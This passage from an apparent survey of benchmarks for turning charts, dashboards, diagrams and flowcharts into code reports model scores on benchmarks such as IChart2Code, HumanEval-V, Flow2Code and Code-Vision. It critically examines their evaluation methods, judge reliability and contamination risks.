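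Level 2 tests chart editing. In a rule-based comparison of the code, Gemini 3 Pro scored 94 for chart type and 86 for layout, but 63 for data and 52 for colour.

Level 1 also gives a rough idea of how much worse models do when they have to read numbers from a picture. Gemini 3 Pro's charts scored 40.7 when the new data came as text and 32.9 when it came as a picture of a table. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 40.6 to 26.4 and GPT-5.2 from 39.3 to 35.4. However, the two sets contain different charts, and judging by the execution rates, the text set has only 36.

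### Editing code that already exists

People who want to change a chart often still have its code. *VisEditBench* (Rahman, Azimlu and colleagues, 2026) gives the model the code, a picture and an instruction. In repair tasks, the picture shows the faulty chart, sometimes with the problem marked by hand. In restyling tasks, it shows a chart whose look the model has to copy. Of the 1,395 tasks, 120 come from complaints on Stack Overflow and GitHub, and most of the rest use charts that models had drawn badly.

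To pass, the code must run and a model judge must give the chart high marks, including at least 90 out of 100 for similarity to the corrected or reference chart. The similarity threshold is strict for repairs, because a legend that covers the data could move to any empty corner, but the corrected chart shows it in only one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 74.5% of the tasks, GPT-5 passed 65.7%, and Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model, passed 51.7%. Claude's code ran in 96% of cases, so most of its failures were visual. It passed 86% of the tasks that change a chart's structure, 70% of those that correct errors and 56% of those that match a reference style.

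Models did better when they could look at their own charts. Rahman and colleagues built an agent around GPT-4o that draws several versions, inspects them and revises the best one. It passed 68.0% of the tasks, compared with 55.8% for GPT-4o alone. The pass rate on style matching rose from 10% to 63%, though this category has only 70 tasks. Apparently, GPT-4o could recognize a wrong style in a finished chart but could not predict from the code how the chart would look.

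### IChart2Code: separate scores for data, appearance and interaction

An interactive chart can look right and still show wrong information. *ICHART2Code* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows a generated heatmap that closely matches the original but displays the wrong text when the user points at a cell.

IChart2Code has 377 tasks covering 20 chart types. The model gets a screenshot, the data files and a written description of the interactions, and writes a single HTML page. The 1,209 interaction requirements include showing a value when the pointer is over a mark, filtering the data and hiding a series by clicking on its legend entry. Human annotators ran and corrected every reference page.

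The evaluation first checks that the page loads offline, avoids critical errors, displays something and contains a chart that isn't blank. A page that fails any of these checks gets zero for every score. For the remaining pages, a program carries out the interactions in a browser, and a model judge answers a list of yes-or-no items written for that chart, about 28 on average. Each score is the percentage of items passed in its category, so a page that passes 5 of 6 data items, 9 of 12 appearance items and 8 of 10 interaction items scores 83, 75 and 80.

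Zhang and colleagues tested four smaller models, none of them a flagship. The table shows their results with a single attempt.

| Model | Passed the gate | Data | Appearance | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96.0% | 76.6 | 59.4 | 78.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 84.6% | 67.2 | 58.1 | 63.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 84.6% | 60.8 | 47.6 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.4% | 35.4 | 24.7 | 31.3 |

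Every model scored lowest on appearance. On average, pages that passed the gate failed 41% of the appearance items, 28% of the interaction items and 26% of the data items. The most common appearance fault was mismatched text and annotations. A likely reason for the low appearance scores is that appearance is the only part the model has to take entirely from the picture, since the data come in a file and the interactions are described in words.

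The judge's errors exaggerate this pattern but don't explain it. Human annotators checked 200 of the charts, and the judge's precision and recall imply that it passed too many data and interaction items. Correcting for its errors would lower Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's data score to about 65 and its interaction score to about 72, and raise its appearance score to about 61. The item lists made the judge much more reliable. Its interaction scores differed from the human scores by an average of 9 points with the list, and by 20 when the same model gave one overall mark.

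Zhang and colleagues also built a system in which one agent tries out the page and another revises the code once. This raised GPT-5.4 mini's interaction score from 63.1 to 74.9. Almost all of the gain came from pages that had failed the gate. Among pages that passed it, the score was about 75 before the revision and 76 after.

### ChartInt: putting a chart into a fixed state

*Beyond Static Charts* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) introduced ChartInt, a larger benchmark with 2,779 tasks, of which 375 test interaction. All its charts use ECharts, a JavaScript charting library. The interaction tests use an ECharts command instead of mouse movements to put the chart into a particular state, such as an open tooltip (a small box of details) on the first bar, and then compare the resulting picture with the reference image.

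This makes the test easy to repeat, but it doesn't check that a user could reach the state with a mouse. The command also finds the bar by its position in the code, so a correct program that lists the bars in a different order could open the tooltip on the wrong one.

GPT-4o judged how faithful the displayed data were on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Reproduction | Interaction | Style adjustment | Data update | Style transfer |
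|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4.77 | 3.77 | 4.21 | 3.08 | 1.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.69 | 3.57 | 3.99 | 3.43 | 2.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.44 | 3.20 | 4.08 | 2.96 | 2.22 |

In a data update, the program has to load new values from a file and keep the chart's style. All three models scored lower on data updates than on interaction. Style transfer, which combines the content of one chart with the look of another, was the hardest task. For instance, GPT-4o turned a line chart into a bar chart because the style reference had bars.

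Gemini 3 Pro's data score fell far more than its other scores between reproduction and interaction. Its score for visual organisation was almost the same as on reproduction (4.69 and 4.68), and its scores for style, text and colour fell only slightly. Bian and colleagues conclude that the interaction logic distracts models from the data. A simpler explanation for at least some of the loss is that the model sees only a picture of the chart, so it has to estimate the numbers that tooltips display. A bar drawn at 62 instead of 62.5 looks fine, but a tooltip reading "62" doesn't match the reference image.

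### Dashboards with linked views

A dashboard shows several charts of the same data, and a click in one often changes the others. *MV-Bench* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,048 dashboards, with an average of 4.4 views each, produced from files made with the dashboard program Tableau. The model gets a screenshot, the data and a specification of the interactions.

The researchers tested five models on 103 of the dashboards. Kimi K2.5 did best overall, with 75.5% for appearance, 21.7% for showing the right data and 11.7% for interaction. GPT-5.4 scored 69.9%, 8.9% and 7.0% on the same measures. Some programs drew plausible bars whose values were not in the data. After up to three rounds of repair, more programs ran, but Kimi K2.5's interaction score fell to 10.6%.

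The gap between appearance and function is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The appearance score averages four similarity measures, and even GLM-4.6V, which got no interaction right, scored 68%. An interaction counts only if every expected change occurs, whereas IChart2Code gives credit for each item. The references are also less certain, because another model, GLM 4.7, wrote their code, and the final checks covered data fields, building and rendering but did not replay the clicks.

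*Dashboard2Code* (Niu, Han and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to explore each of 180 dashboards by clicking, without being told what the controls do, and then write the code. Gemini 3 Pro scored 79.4 out of 100 when it received the page's structure as text along with the screenshots, GPT-5.1 scored 60.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50.5. Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.2 on dashboards with the most complex links between controls and charts.

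Gemini 3 Pro seems to have guessed much of the behaviour without testing it. When given the page structure, it successfully tried 65% of the components. With only screenshots, it tried 21%, but its overall score fell by just four points, to 75.2. The labels probably helped, since it is easy to guess what a menu called "Country" does. When Niu and colleagues replaced the labels with neutral ones such as "Option1", a judge's score for how well the code reproduced the original logic fell from 81.9 to 60.3.

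### Which demand costs the most

The scales differ too much to compare scores across these benchmarks, but comparisons within each one suggest that working from data files lowers strong models' scores the most. The most direct evidence comes from RealChart2Code, which uses the same figures with and without the files. Data scores are higher on IChart2Code, perhaps because most of its tasks have a single file prepared for that chart.

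Changing state is easier on a single chart, at least when the instructions say what should happen, and much harder when one click has to update several views. Arranging panels is mainly a problem for weaker models. The difficulty of reading values is the least certain, because a judge looking at a chart often can't see a small error that a tooltip can reveal.

None of these papers tested the flagship models of late 2026. Most of the results also come from a single attempt, in which the model could not open the data file, run its program or look at the resulting chart. An agent that can do these things should avoid many of the crashes, but the repair rounds on MV-Bench suggest that it could still plot the wrong data.

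## HumanEval-V: programming problems that cannot be solved without the diagram

Unit tests can check programs written from diagrams, so these benchmarks don't need to compare images. However, each problem must be designed so that a model can't solve it from the text alone.

For *MMCode*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2024) collected 3,548 problems and their 6,620 images from ten programming sites. More than half of the problems come from the contest site Codeforces. They checked the images by hand to remove decorative ones, such as anime screenshots, and chose 263 problems as a test set.

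GPT-4V, the best model Li and colleagues tested, solved 19.4% of the problems with the images and 18.3% without them. Gemini Pro solved 5.7% without images, while its multimodal version solved 5.0% with them. Li and colleagues conclude that the images help, based on GPT-4V's gain of at most three problems. In *HumanEval-V*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue from the same results that the images made little difference because the text already contained most of the information.

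In one MMCode problem, the program has to find an order in which sticks lying on a square table can be pulled off over one edge without touching the others. The text gives the size of the table and the direction of movement, and the input gives the coordinates of every stick. The picture makes the movement easier to imagine but adds no information needed to solve the problem.

The scores may also be similar because the models could not use the images, or because they remembered solutions to these public problems from training. For example, some images contain pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, which should be useful. But GPT-4V solved 50% of this small group of problems without the images and 40% with them. Still, Zhang and colleagues have some evidence for their view. When they searched MMCode for material, fewer than 5% of the problems they looked at met their standards, and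 many of the images were unnecessary.

### How HumanEval-V makes the diagram necessary

Zhang and colleagues took ideas from problems on contest sites and on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, then wrote new tasks and drew new diagrams in PowerPoint. Four experienced programmers each spent more than 200 hours on the work. Because the tasks are new, a model can't solve them by recalling the answer to the original problem.

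In one Codeforces problem, the program has to shrink a grid by a factor k, given in the input. The HumanEval-V version doesn't mention the factor. The model has to work out from the examples in the diagram that each two-by-two block becomes a single cell, and how the numbers in the block determine the new cell's number, for instance by taking the smallest. In a variant, the blocks are three by three.

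The programmers first made 100 tasks in this way. They then used GPT-4o to generate ideas for changes, such as a different direction of folding or another arithmetic rule, and wrote up to two variants of each task from these ideas, which brought the benchmark to 253 tasks. Models often solved one version of a task and failed another, which Zhang and colleagues take as evidence that the variants are different enough to be worth including. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since they drew only six samples per task.

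Each task consists of a diagram, the opening lines of a Python function and a set of unit tests. The diagram is at most 1,024 pixels wide or high, so models don't need to read fine detail. The opening lines name the inputs and the output and briefly state the goal. Each task has at least five tests, usually ten, which together run every branch of the reference solution. The solutions are about as simple as those in HumanEval, so most failures should come from misunderstanding the diagram.

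An earlier version of HumanEval-V had 108 tasks. Zhang and colleagues still describe that version on the project's website, where GPT-4o has a pass@1 of 13%. On the later version's 253 tasks, GPT-4o scored 24.1% when it wrote code directly from the diagram. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so they don't show that the model improved.

### A task about the distance between two numbers

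In one task, the function receives a list of numbers and two positions in the list. The text specifies only that the function should calculate the distance between the two elements, rounded to two decimal places. Worked examples in the diagram show what "distance" means.

The distance between two elements in a list is the sum of the squares of the numbers between them. In the first example, the list is 3, −1, 0, 2, −9, −7, and the distance between the 3 and the 2 is (−1)² + 0² = 1. In the second example, the list ends in 7, −3, 1, and the distance between the 7 and the 1 is (−3)² = 9.

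One of the tests repeats the first example. Another uses the list 2, −3, −1, −1, −2, −2, 3, −3 and checks the distance between the 2 and the 3, which should be 9 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 19.

A programmer who had only the text would probably subtract one number from the other. This gives the correct answer, 1, in the first test, but it also gives 1 in the second, where that is wrong. A program that ignored the diagram could therefore have passed if the task had only one test.

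Pixtral 124B, an open model, and OpenAI's o1 both used sums of squares, as the rule requires, but included the wrong numbers. The o1 model squared the two chosen elements instead of the numbers between them, which gives 3² + 2² = 13 in the first test. Pixtral squared the chosen elements as well as the numbers between them, which gives 9 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 14. Its description also included a calculation the diagram doesn't contain, (−2)² + 7² = 53.

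### Removing the diagram, or replacing it with a description

In the first of two control experiments, Zhang and colleagues gave five proprietary models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the opening lines of each function without the diagram. None of the models solved any task.

In the second, the models received a human-written description, typically about 400 tokens long, instead of the diagram. All five passed more than 90% of the tasks. GPT-4o's pass@3 was 96.5%, compared with 40.5% when it wrote the description itself.

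The first control confirms that the text doesn't reveal the answers. It also makes it unlikely that the models had memorised solutions they could recall from the function's opening lines. It is weak evidence of how hard the diagrams are, because the text omits the rule on purpose, so a model without the diagram would score zero even if the diagram were very easy.

The second control shows that these models could write the required programs once they knew what the programs should do. It also checks the benchmark itself, because the models could not have passed more than 90% of the tasks if many of the tests had been wrong or had required something the annotators had missed in the diagram.

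Together, the controls indicate that most of the difficulty lies in two steps, reading the diagram's numbers, arrows and colours and then working out the rule that connects them. The human descriptions help with both, since they list the facts in the diagram and also explain the pattern. The jump to over 90% therefore doesn't show that models fail only because they misread the diagram.

In another task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the diagram correctly but got the rule wrong. The diagram shows a list that starts as 5, −1, then becomes −1, 5, −1, 5, and then 5, −1, 5, −1, 5, −1. Each step adds two numbers and switches which number comes first. Claude copied every row correctly, including the six numbers in the third row, but then stated that the length doubles at each step, which would give that row eight.

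This failure may be common. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the models' descriptions with the human ones and rate them from 1 to 3. GPT-4o's own descriptions averaged 2.8 for identifying basic elements such as shapes and numbers, but 1.6 for understanding the patterns and operations. These ratings are weak evidence, because descriptions that led to a correct program scored only slightly higher (2.9 and 2.0). A better test would give the models the contents of the diagram as text without explaining the rule, because if they still failed, reading the picture would not be their main problem.

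The controls also don't show how well people do with the diagrams. Zhang and colleagues call many of the tasks trivial for humans, but this seems to rest on the judgement of the four annotators, who solved and reviewed each other's tasks. The annotators had spent hundreds of hours with such diagrams, and an outside programmer might miss some of the rules.

### Four ways from the diagram to the program

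Zhang and colleagues tested 22 models in four ways. In the direct method, the model sees the diagram and immediately writes the program. In the second method, it first writes out its reasoning. In the third, it describes the problem and then writes the program from that description, without seeing the diagram again. The fourth method also starts with the model's own description, but GPT-4o writes the program.

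The table shows pass@1 for eight of the models. The results date from late 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Direct | With reasoning | Own description | Own description, GPT-4o writes the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.1 | 36.8 | 33.2 | 31.6 |
| GPT-4o | 24.1 | 27.7 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23.3 | 22.9 | 28.5 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.9 | 15.8 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
| Pixtral 124B | 12.6 | 16.6 | 21.3 | 21.3 |
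| InternVL 2.5 78B | 12.3 | 13.4 | 17.8 | 21.7 |
| Pixtral 12B | 4.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| Phi-3.5-V 4B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.9 |

Zhang and colleagues also tested o1, which reasons at length before it answers. It scored 40.6%, higher than Claude's 36.8%, which is the score people usually quote from this study. QVQ-72B-Preview, an open reasoning model, scored 19.0%. In 35% of its attempts, it produced no valid program within the 20,000-token limit.

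The fourth method shows how much of a model's failure comes from programming. Phi-3.5-V solved nothing by itself, but GPT-4o could write correct programs from some of its descriptions. Pixtral 12B more than doubled its score with GPT-4o's help. Even so, no model with fewer than 70 billion parameters scored above 14%, so most of the small models' descriptions were missing something essential or contained errors. Claude scored no better when GPT-4o did the programming.

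Zhang and colleagues conclude that models generally do best when they describe the diagram and GPT-4o writes the code. This is true of most of the open models, but Claude and GPT-4o had their best pass@1 when they reasoned with the diagram in view, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did best when it programmed from its own description. A model that writes code from a description can't go back and check the diagram. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, since two points is only five tasks.

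The choice of GPT-4o as the programmer hardly affected the results. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, the 22 models' scores correlated almost perfectly with the original ones.

### More attempts and feedback from the tests

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better with many attempts. Zhang and colleagues drew 200 programs per task and estimated that Claude would solve 74.3% of the tasks at least once in 100 attempts (pass@100). Claude could therefore occasionally find the right rule for many of the tasks it usually failed.

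Some of these successes may be lucky guesses. A model that knows the distance task involves squares could try including both endpoints, one or neither, and would soon find the right version. The tests can reject wrong guesses, but someone facing a new diagram usually has no such tests. It would help to know how many tasks a model can solve in a hundred attempts without the diagram. The score of zero in the first control doesn't answer this, because Zhang and colleagues don't say how many attempts the models had in that experiment.

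In another experiment, models whose programs failed received the error message or the inputs and expected outputs of the failed tests, and could then revise their answers. Claude reached 55.3% after four rounds of revision.

Zhang and colleagues examined the corrected programs and found that about 90% of the corrections came from a better understanding of the diagram and the task. The rest handled special cases that the tests had revealed. The instructions prohibited copying the expected outputs into the program, and no model did so.

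The feedback still gives the model information that the diagram doesn't contain. In the distance task, a failed test would reveal that the answer for the second list is 19. This is another worked example, given as text, and it rules out several wrong rules. The benchmark then scores the revised program on the same tests, much as Guo and colleagues repaired webpages using the actions they later used to score them. The 55.3% is a good measure of how well Claude used feedback but not of how well it understood the diagrams.

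### Which diagrams models get wrong

Zhang and colleagues report that models struggle with spatial transformations, topological relationships and dynamic patterns. A spatial transformation moves or reshapes something, such as by rotating or folding a grid. Topological relationships are about how things connect, such as which cells are next to each other or which shape lies inside another. Dynamic patterns develop according to a rule, like a spiral or the growing list that Claude misread.

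The five proprietary models did about as well in these three areas as on the whole benchmark, so the results don't show that the areas are unusually hard. Their average pass@3 was 38% in each area and between 35% and 38% overall, depending on the run.

Models had a pass@3 of about 32% on both transformation tasks and tasks that repeat a calculation over several steps. They had particular difficulty with some dynamic patterns (spirals, zigzags and circular arrangements) and some spatial transformations (stacking, shifting and splitting). They also struggled with sorting and absolute values, although both are easy to program. Most diagrams combine several of these features, so it is hard to tell which one made a model fail.

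Neither the complexity of the reference program nor the length of the human description predicted failure well, except at the extremes. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models and people find different things difficult. However, program complexity and description length are only indirect measures of difficulty. For example, the rule in the distance task takes one sentence to state and a line or two to program, but a reader could easily miss that the endpoints don't count.

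Good results on other visual benchmarks didn't guarantee a good result on HumanEval-V. Llama-3.2-V 90B scored 92.3 on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, compared with 84.9 for GPT-4o. On HumanEval-V, with GPT-4o writing the code, Llama's pass@3 was 11.0% and GPT-4o's was 40.5%. Questions about science diagrams are often multiple choice, and a model can sometimes answer them from general knowledge. The rules in HumanEval-V are new, and a program that only partly follows one will usually fail a test.

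### Scores of newer models

No leading proprietary model from 2025 or 2026 appears to have a published score on HumanEval-V. The journal version, *HumanEval-V* (2026), came out in May and covers 27 models, but its main result is still Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36.8%.

The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (January 2026) gives newer HumanEval-V scores for small open models. In it, StepFun, a Chinese AI company, compares its own model with four others of similar size. The report also gives their scores on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems given only as text.

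| Model | HumanEval-V | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| STEP3-VL-10B | 66.1 | 75.8 |
| MiMo-VL 7B | 32.0 | 39.7 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash 9B | 29.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking 8B | 26.9 | 51.1 |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 24.3 | 45.9 |

Scores have risen a lot since 2024. InternVL 2.5 8B scored 0.8% when it wrote the code itself, and its successor of the same size scored 24.3%. STEP3-VL-10B scores far higher than both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, although it is small enough to run on a single graphics card. Today's leading models would probably score higher still, so the 36.8% does not measure what they can do.

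Part of the increase may come from longer reasoning. StepFun let its model write up to 65,536 tokens per answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues limited most models to 2,048. With more tokens, a model can test a possible rule against every example in the diagram before it writes the program.

Programming skill doesn't explain the order of the other four models. GLM-4.6V-Flash has by far the lowest score on LiveCodeBench but beats Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5 on HumanEval-V. This fits the earlier finding that the main difficulty is understanding the diagram.

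StepFun's lead should be read with some caution, because the company ran all the tests itself and HumanEval-V has been public since 2024. It removed training examples whose text matched benchmark items, but a text check can miss tasks whose important information is in the picture, as with Design2Code.

Code-Vision, which gives models programming problems as flowcharts, has a subset also called HumanEval-V, so scores published under that name may refer to either benchmark. StepFun credits Zhang and colleagues for the benchmark it used, so its scores belong with the ones above. Scores on the Code-Vision subset are not comparable with those scores because the tasks are different.

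## Flow2Code and Code-Vision: turning flowcharts and other software diagrams into programs

Flow2Code and Code-Vision, both from 2025, test whether models can write code from flowcharts of working programs, and use unit tests to check the answers. A flowchart shows every step, so the model only has to follow the arrows and write the steps as code, whereas HumanEval-V requires it to work out a rule from the diagrams.

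### Making charts from finished programs

*Flow2Code* (He, Zeng et al., 2025) uses 5,622 solutions in 15 languages from four existing text benchmarks. Most are short functions, with an average of 316 characters, but those from ClassEval, one of the four benchmarks, are whole Python classes.

Visustin, a program that converts code into flowcharts, drew two charts of each solution. The boxes in the code flowchart contain lines of code. The UML flowchart shows the same steps in the notation of the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams for software. GPT-4o made a third version, the pseudocode flowchart, by rewriting the text in the boxes in plain English without changing the boxes or arrows. This gave 16,866 charts, averaging about 11 boxes each.

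Gemini 2.0 checked the rewritten text, and if it found a mistake, GPT-4o tried again up to five times. Human reviewers then accepted 94% of a sample of 100 charts of each type, so faulty charts probably cause some of the failures. One of the paper's examples seems to contain such a fault. GPT-4o rewrote the condition "b ?", which is true in Python when b is not zero, as a check that b equals zero. GPT-4o was told not to change the arrows, so the yes and no exits would now be reversed.

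*CODE-VISION* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also used a language model to design the charts. Given a problem description and a correct solution, GPT-4o described the flowchart in Mermaid, a text notation that software can turn into a diagram. The researchers reviewed the rendered charts and corrected unclear or illogical ones by hand. The benchmark has 438 problems: the 164 from HumanEval, plus 149 algorithm problems and 125 mathematics problems, both from the practice site LeetCode. The model being tested receives the chart and the opening lines of a Python function, which it has to complete.

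### From code to chart and back

One of Code-Vision's worked examples checks whether a number is a palindrome, meaning that it reads the same in both directions. With shorter variable names, the program is:

```python
def is_palindrome(x):
    if x < 0:
        return False
    rev = 0
    rest = x
    while rest != 0:
        digit = rest % 10
        rev = rev * 10 + digit
        rest = rest // 10
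    return rev == x
```

The loop moves the last digit of the number to the end of "rev" until no digits remain. A flowchart omits the words "if" and "while", so only the arrows distinguish a branch from a loop. The table condenses the chart to five boxes.

| Box | Content | Arrows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is x < 0? | Yes: output False. No: box 2 |
| 2 | Set rev to 0 and rest to x | Box 3 |
| 3 | Is rest ≠ 0? | Yes: box 4. No: box 5 |
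| 4 | Move the last digit of rest to the end of rev | Back to box 3 |
| 5 | Is rev = x? | Yes: output True. No: output False |

For x = 121, box 4 runs three times. The value of rev goes from 0 to 1, then 12, then 121, while rest goes from 121 to 12, then 1, then 0. Box 5 then compares rev with x. They are equal, so the output is True.

If a model swaps the exits of box 1, the program returns False for 121 and fails the first test. For −121, it loops forever, because whole-number division in Python rounds down, so −1 divided by 10 is −1 again.

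If the model misses the arrow from box 4 back to box 3 and continues to box 5, it will write "if" where the original has "while". The program then removes one digit from 121, compares 1 with 121 and returns False. This error is less visible because the program still passes six of the example's nine tests, including those for 0, 9, 10 and all negative numbers. It fails only on the three palindromes with more than one digit. Pass@1 gives no credit for the six passed tests, so the model fails the whole problem because of one missed arrow.

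### Pass rates by chart type and language

The table shows the average pass@1 on Flow2Code for models from 2024. The average gives equal weight to 27 combinations of source and language, although some have 50 problems and others 611.

| Model | Code flowchart | UML flowchart | Pseudocode flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.5 | 75.6 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 71.2 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 70.4 | 69.6 | 59.8 |
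| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.4 | 48.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 35.1 | 32.6 | 29.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 62.9 | 54.1 | 47.8 |

Most models did worst on pseudocode flowcharts, probably because the English text leaves out details that the tests depend on, such as the exact name of a method. The logic itself may not be harder to follow in plain English. With pseudocode flowcharts instead of code flowcharts, GPT-4o's pass rate on the HumanEval problems rose from 82.9% to 85.4% in Python but fell from 86.0% to 36.0% in JavaScript. On whole classes, it fell from 47% to 9%.

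Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the exception, scoring higher on pseudocode. Its low score on code flowcharts may be due more to the prompt than to its ability to read charts. Flow2Code and Code-Vision both include HumanEval's 164 Python problems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 49.4% of them from Flow2Code's code flowcharts and 82.3% from Code-Vision's charts, even though Code-Vision used an older version of the model. GPT-4o solved 82.9% and 93.9%. Code-Vision's prompt includes the function's opening lines and an instruction to import any packages needed. Flow2Code's prompt includes neither and forbids any code that the chart doesn't show, so a model that follows it strictly could leave out something the program needs.

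The differences between programming languages are also hard to interpret. He and colleagues report that models are notably strong in PHP, where three of them passed every MBXP problem. One of the three, LLaVA-OneVision-72B, passed only 24% of the PHP problems from McEval, another source, so the MBXP tests for PHP are probably too easy. In Java, no model passed more than 36% of the McEval problems with code flowcharts, but Gemini 2.0 Flash passed about 90% of the problems from each of the other two sources. HTML has one of the lowest averages, 24%, which is unsurprising because an HTML file has no branches or loops for a flowchart to show.

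### The effect of fine-tuning

The fine-tuned model in the table was trained on nine tenths of Flow2Code's data. Its average score on code flowcharts rose by 28 points, and its score on MBXP's C# problems rose from 3.6% to 81.3%.

These gains are probably inflated, because the scores fit the complete problem sets and not the tenth that the researchers set aside for testing. For example, the fine-tuned model scored 79.88% on HumanEval's Python problems, which is 131 out of 164 and can't be a score out of 16. If the model was tested on the complete sets, most of the test problems were in its training data, along with their solutions. Even testing only on the held-out tenth might not be enough, since the same problem appears in several languages and the model could be trained on the Python version and tested on the Java version.

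Two of the scores after fine-tuning also look like testing errors. With UML flowcharts, the fine-tuned model scored 0% on McEval's C# and Visual Basic problems, down from 48% and 50% before fine-tuning. But it passed 83% of MBXP's C# problems with the same type of chart.

### Difficulty, and the same chart as text

In Flow2Code, pass rates fell in most programming languages as the problems got harder. Code-Vision gives the clearest figures for this drop, and it also tests the models with Mermaid text instead of the flowchart image. The table shows pass@1 on Code-Vision's 149 algorithm problems for models from 2024.

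| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | All, flowchart | All, Mermaid text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.1 | 89.3 | 79.3 | 87.9 | 85.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 77.3 | 48.3 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.9 | 72.0 | 44.8 | 71.8 | 72.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 40.0 | 32.0 | 10.3 | 30.2 | 39.6 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 22.2 | 9.3 | 0.0 | 11.4 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 17.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 18.1 |

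Wang and colleagues conclude that multimodal models struggle with visually complex logic, but this is true only of the weaker models. The two open models in the table solved about twice as many problems from the text as from the picture. The three strongest models did about as well with the picture as with the text, so reading the chart was not their main problem, even in 2024.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given Mermaid text instead of pictures, its score still fell from 82.2% on easy problems to 44.8% on hard ones. The drop was similar with pictures, so it is not mainly visual either, even though hard charts are longer (19 boxes on average, compared with 13 for easy ones). There are only 29 hard algorithm problems, so each one counts for 3.4 percentage points.

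Even with the text, none of the open models solved more than a third of the easy problems, so a large part of their difficulty was in following the logic or writing the code. More than a tenth of their programs didn't compile. When the proprietary models failed, their programs mostly ran but returned a wrong answer.

The paper's abstract compares GPT-4o's 79.3% on hard problems with 15% for the best open model, but the two numbers come from different sets of problems. Llama-3.2-90B scored 15% on the hard mathematics problems, where GPT-4o scored 77.5%. All the open models scored zero on the hard algorithm problems.

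### What the chart gives away

Flow2Code and Code-Vision give the model a chart made from the solution, so it doesn't have to devise the algorithm, which is often the hardest part of a programming problem. High scores are therefore evidence that a model can turn a given algorithm into code, but not that it can devise one itself.

*Exploring the Potential of Program Flowcharts on Code Generation Using Multimodal LLMs*, by Toi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), tests how much a flowchart helps. GPT-4o attempted 132 problems from the contest site AtCoder, first with the problem statement alone and then with a Visustin flowchart of a correct solution added. Its average accuracy across four levels of difficulty rose from 74.9% to 85.1%. Flowcharts that left out the inner steps helped less. Accuracy was 71.9% with the coarsest charts, slightly lower than with no chart, and rose to 75.1% and 83.1% as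 the charts became more detailed. The benefit therefore seems to come from the details of the solution.

Wang and colleagues also tested the models without the charts. GPT-4o solved only 24.8% of the algorithm problems, and Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 11.4%. The paper describes the text in this test as the problem description, but the evaluation prompt it prints contains only the function's opening lines. If the models saw only those lines, the result shows that they need a specification, but it doesn't show whether a flowchart is better than a normal problem statement.

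A model may be able to solve some problems without even transcribing the chart. In the palindrome example, Code-Vision's chart has an output box stating that x is a palindrome, and the function's name also reveals the purpose. A model could ignore the arrows, compare the digits with their reverse in one line of Python and pass all nine tests. In another problem, the chart showed a recursive procedure, one that calls itself, but Llama-3.2-90B solved the problem with dynamic programming, which stores intermediate results. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model understood the purpose of the chart. That may be right, but it also means that a correct answer doesn't prove the model followed the chart. Models may also have seen the solutions in training, because those to HumanEval have been public since 2021 and those to many LeetCode problems are easy to find. Changing one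 step of a familiar algorithm would make a stricter test, because a model that reproduced the usual version would fail.

Still, transcription is worth testing. When a flowchart is the specification for a payment system, a developer should implement the procedure it shows, not invent a better one. He et al. point out that people who can't program can read flowcharts, so they could check the procedure before a model turns it into code. Failures are also easier to explain than those on HumanEval-V, because the model doesn't have to discover a rule.

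Transcribing flowcharts into code was not trivial for the models of 2024 either. On the hardest AtCoder problems in the study by Toi and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 55.5% when it was given the full flowchart. It still failed the other 44.5%, even though the image showed a working solution and the prompt included that information.

The larger weakness is that these benchmarks don't test whether a model notices that a chart is incomplete. Someone who draws a flowchart before the code exists may leave a step vague or forget what happens when a list is empty. The benchmarks' charts have none of these gaps, because software drew them neatly from finished code.

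### M2Eval: diagrams of classes and design patterns

A flowchart shows the order of steps, but many software diagrams show how a program is organised. A UML class diagram, for example, lists the program's classes, each class's data and methods, and the connections between classes. It usually doesn't show what happens inside a method, so the model has to work out more of the program than it would from a flowchart.

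Chai, Yang and colleagues (2025) included such diagrams in M2Eval, the benchmark they introduced in *Multilingual Multimodal Software Developer for Code Generation*. They used a language model to draft Python problems, solutions and tests and to make a diagram from each solution, then corrected the results by hand. They then deleted from each problem's text whatever its diagram already showed. Volunteers translated the problems into nine more programming languages. Because the 300 items come from only 30 problems and 30 diagrams, a difference of a point or two between models means little.

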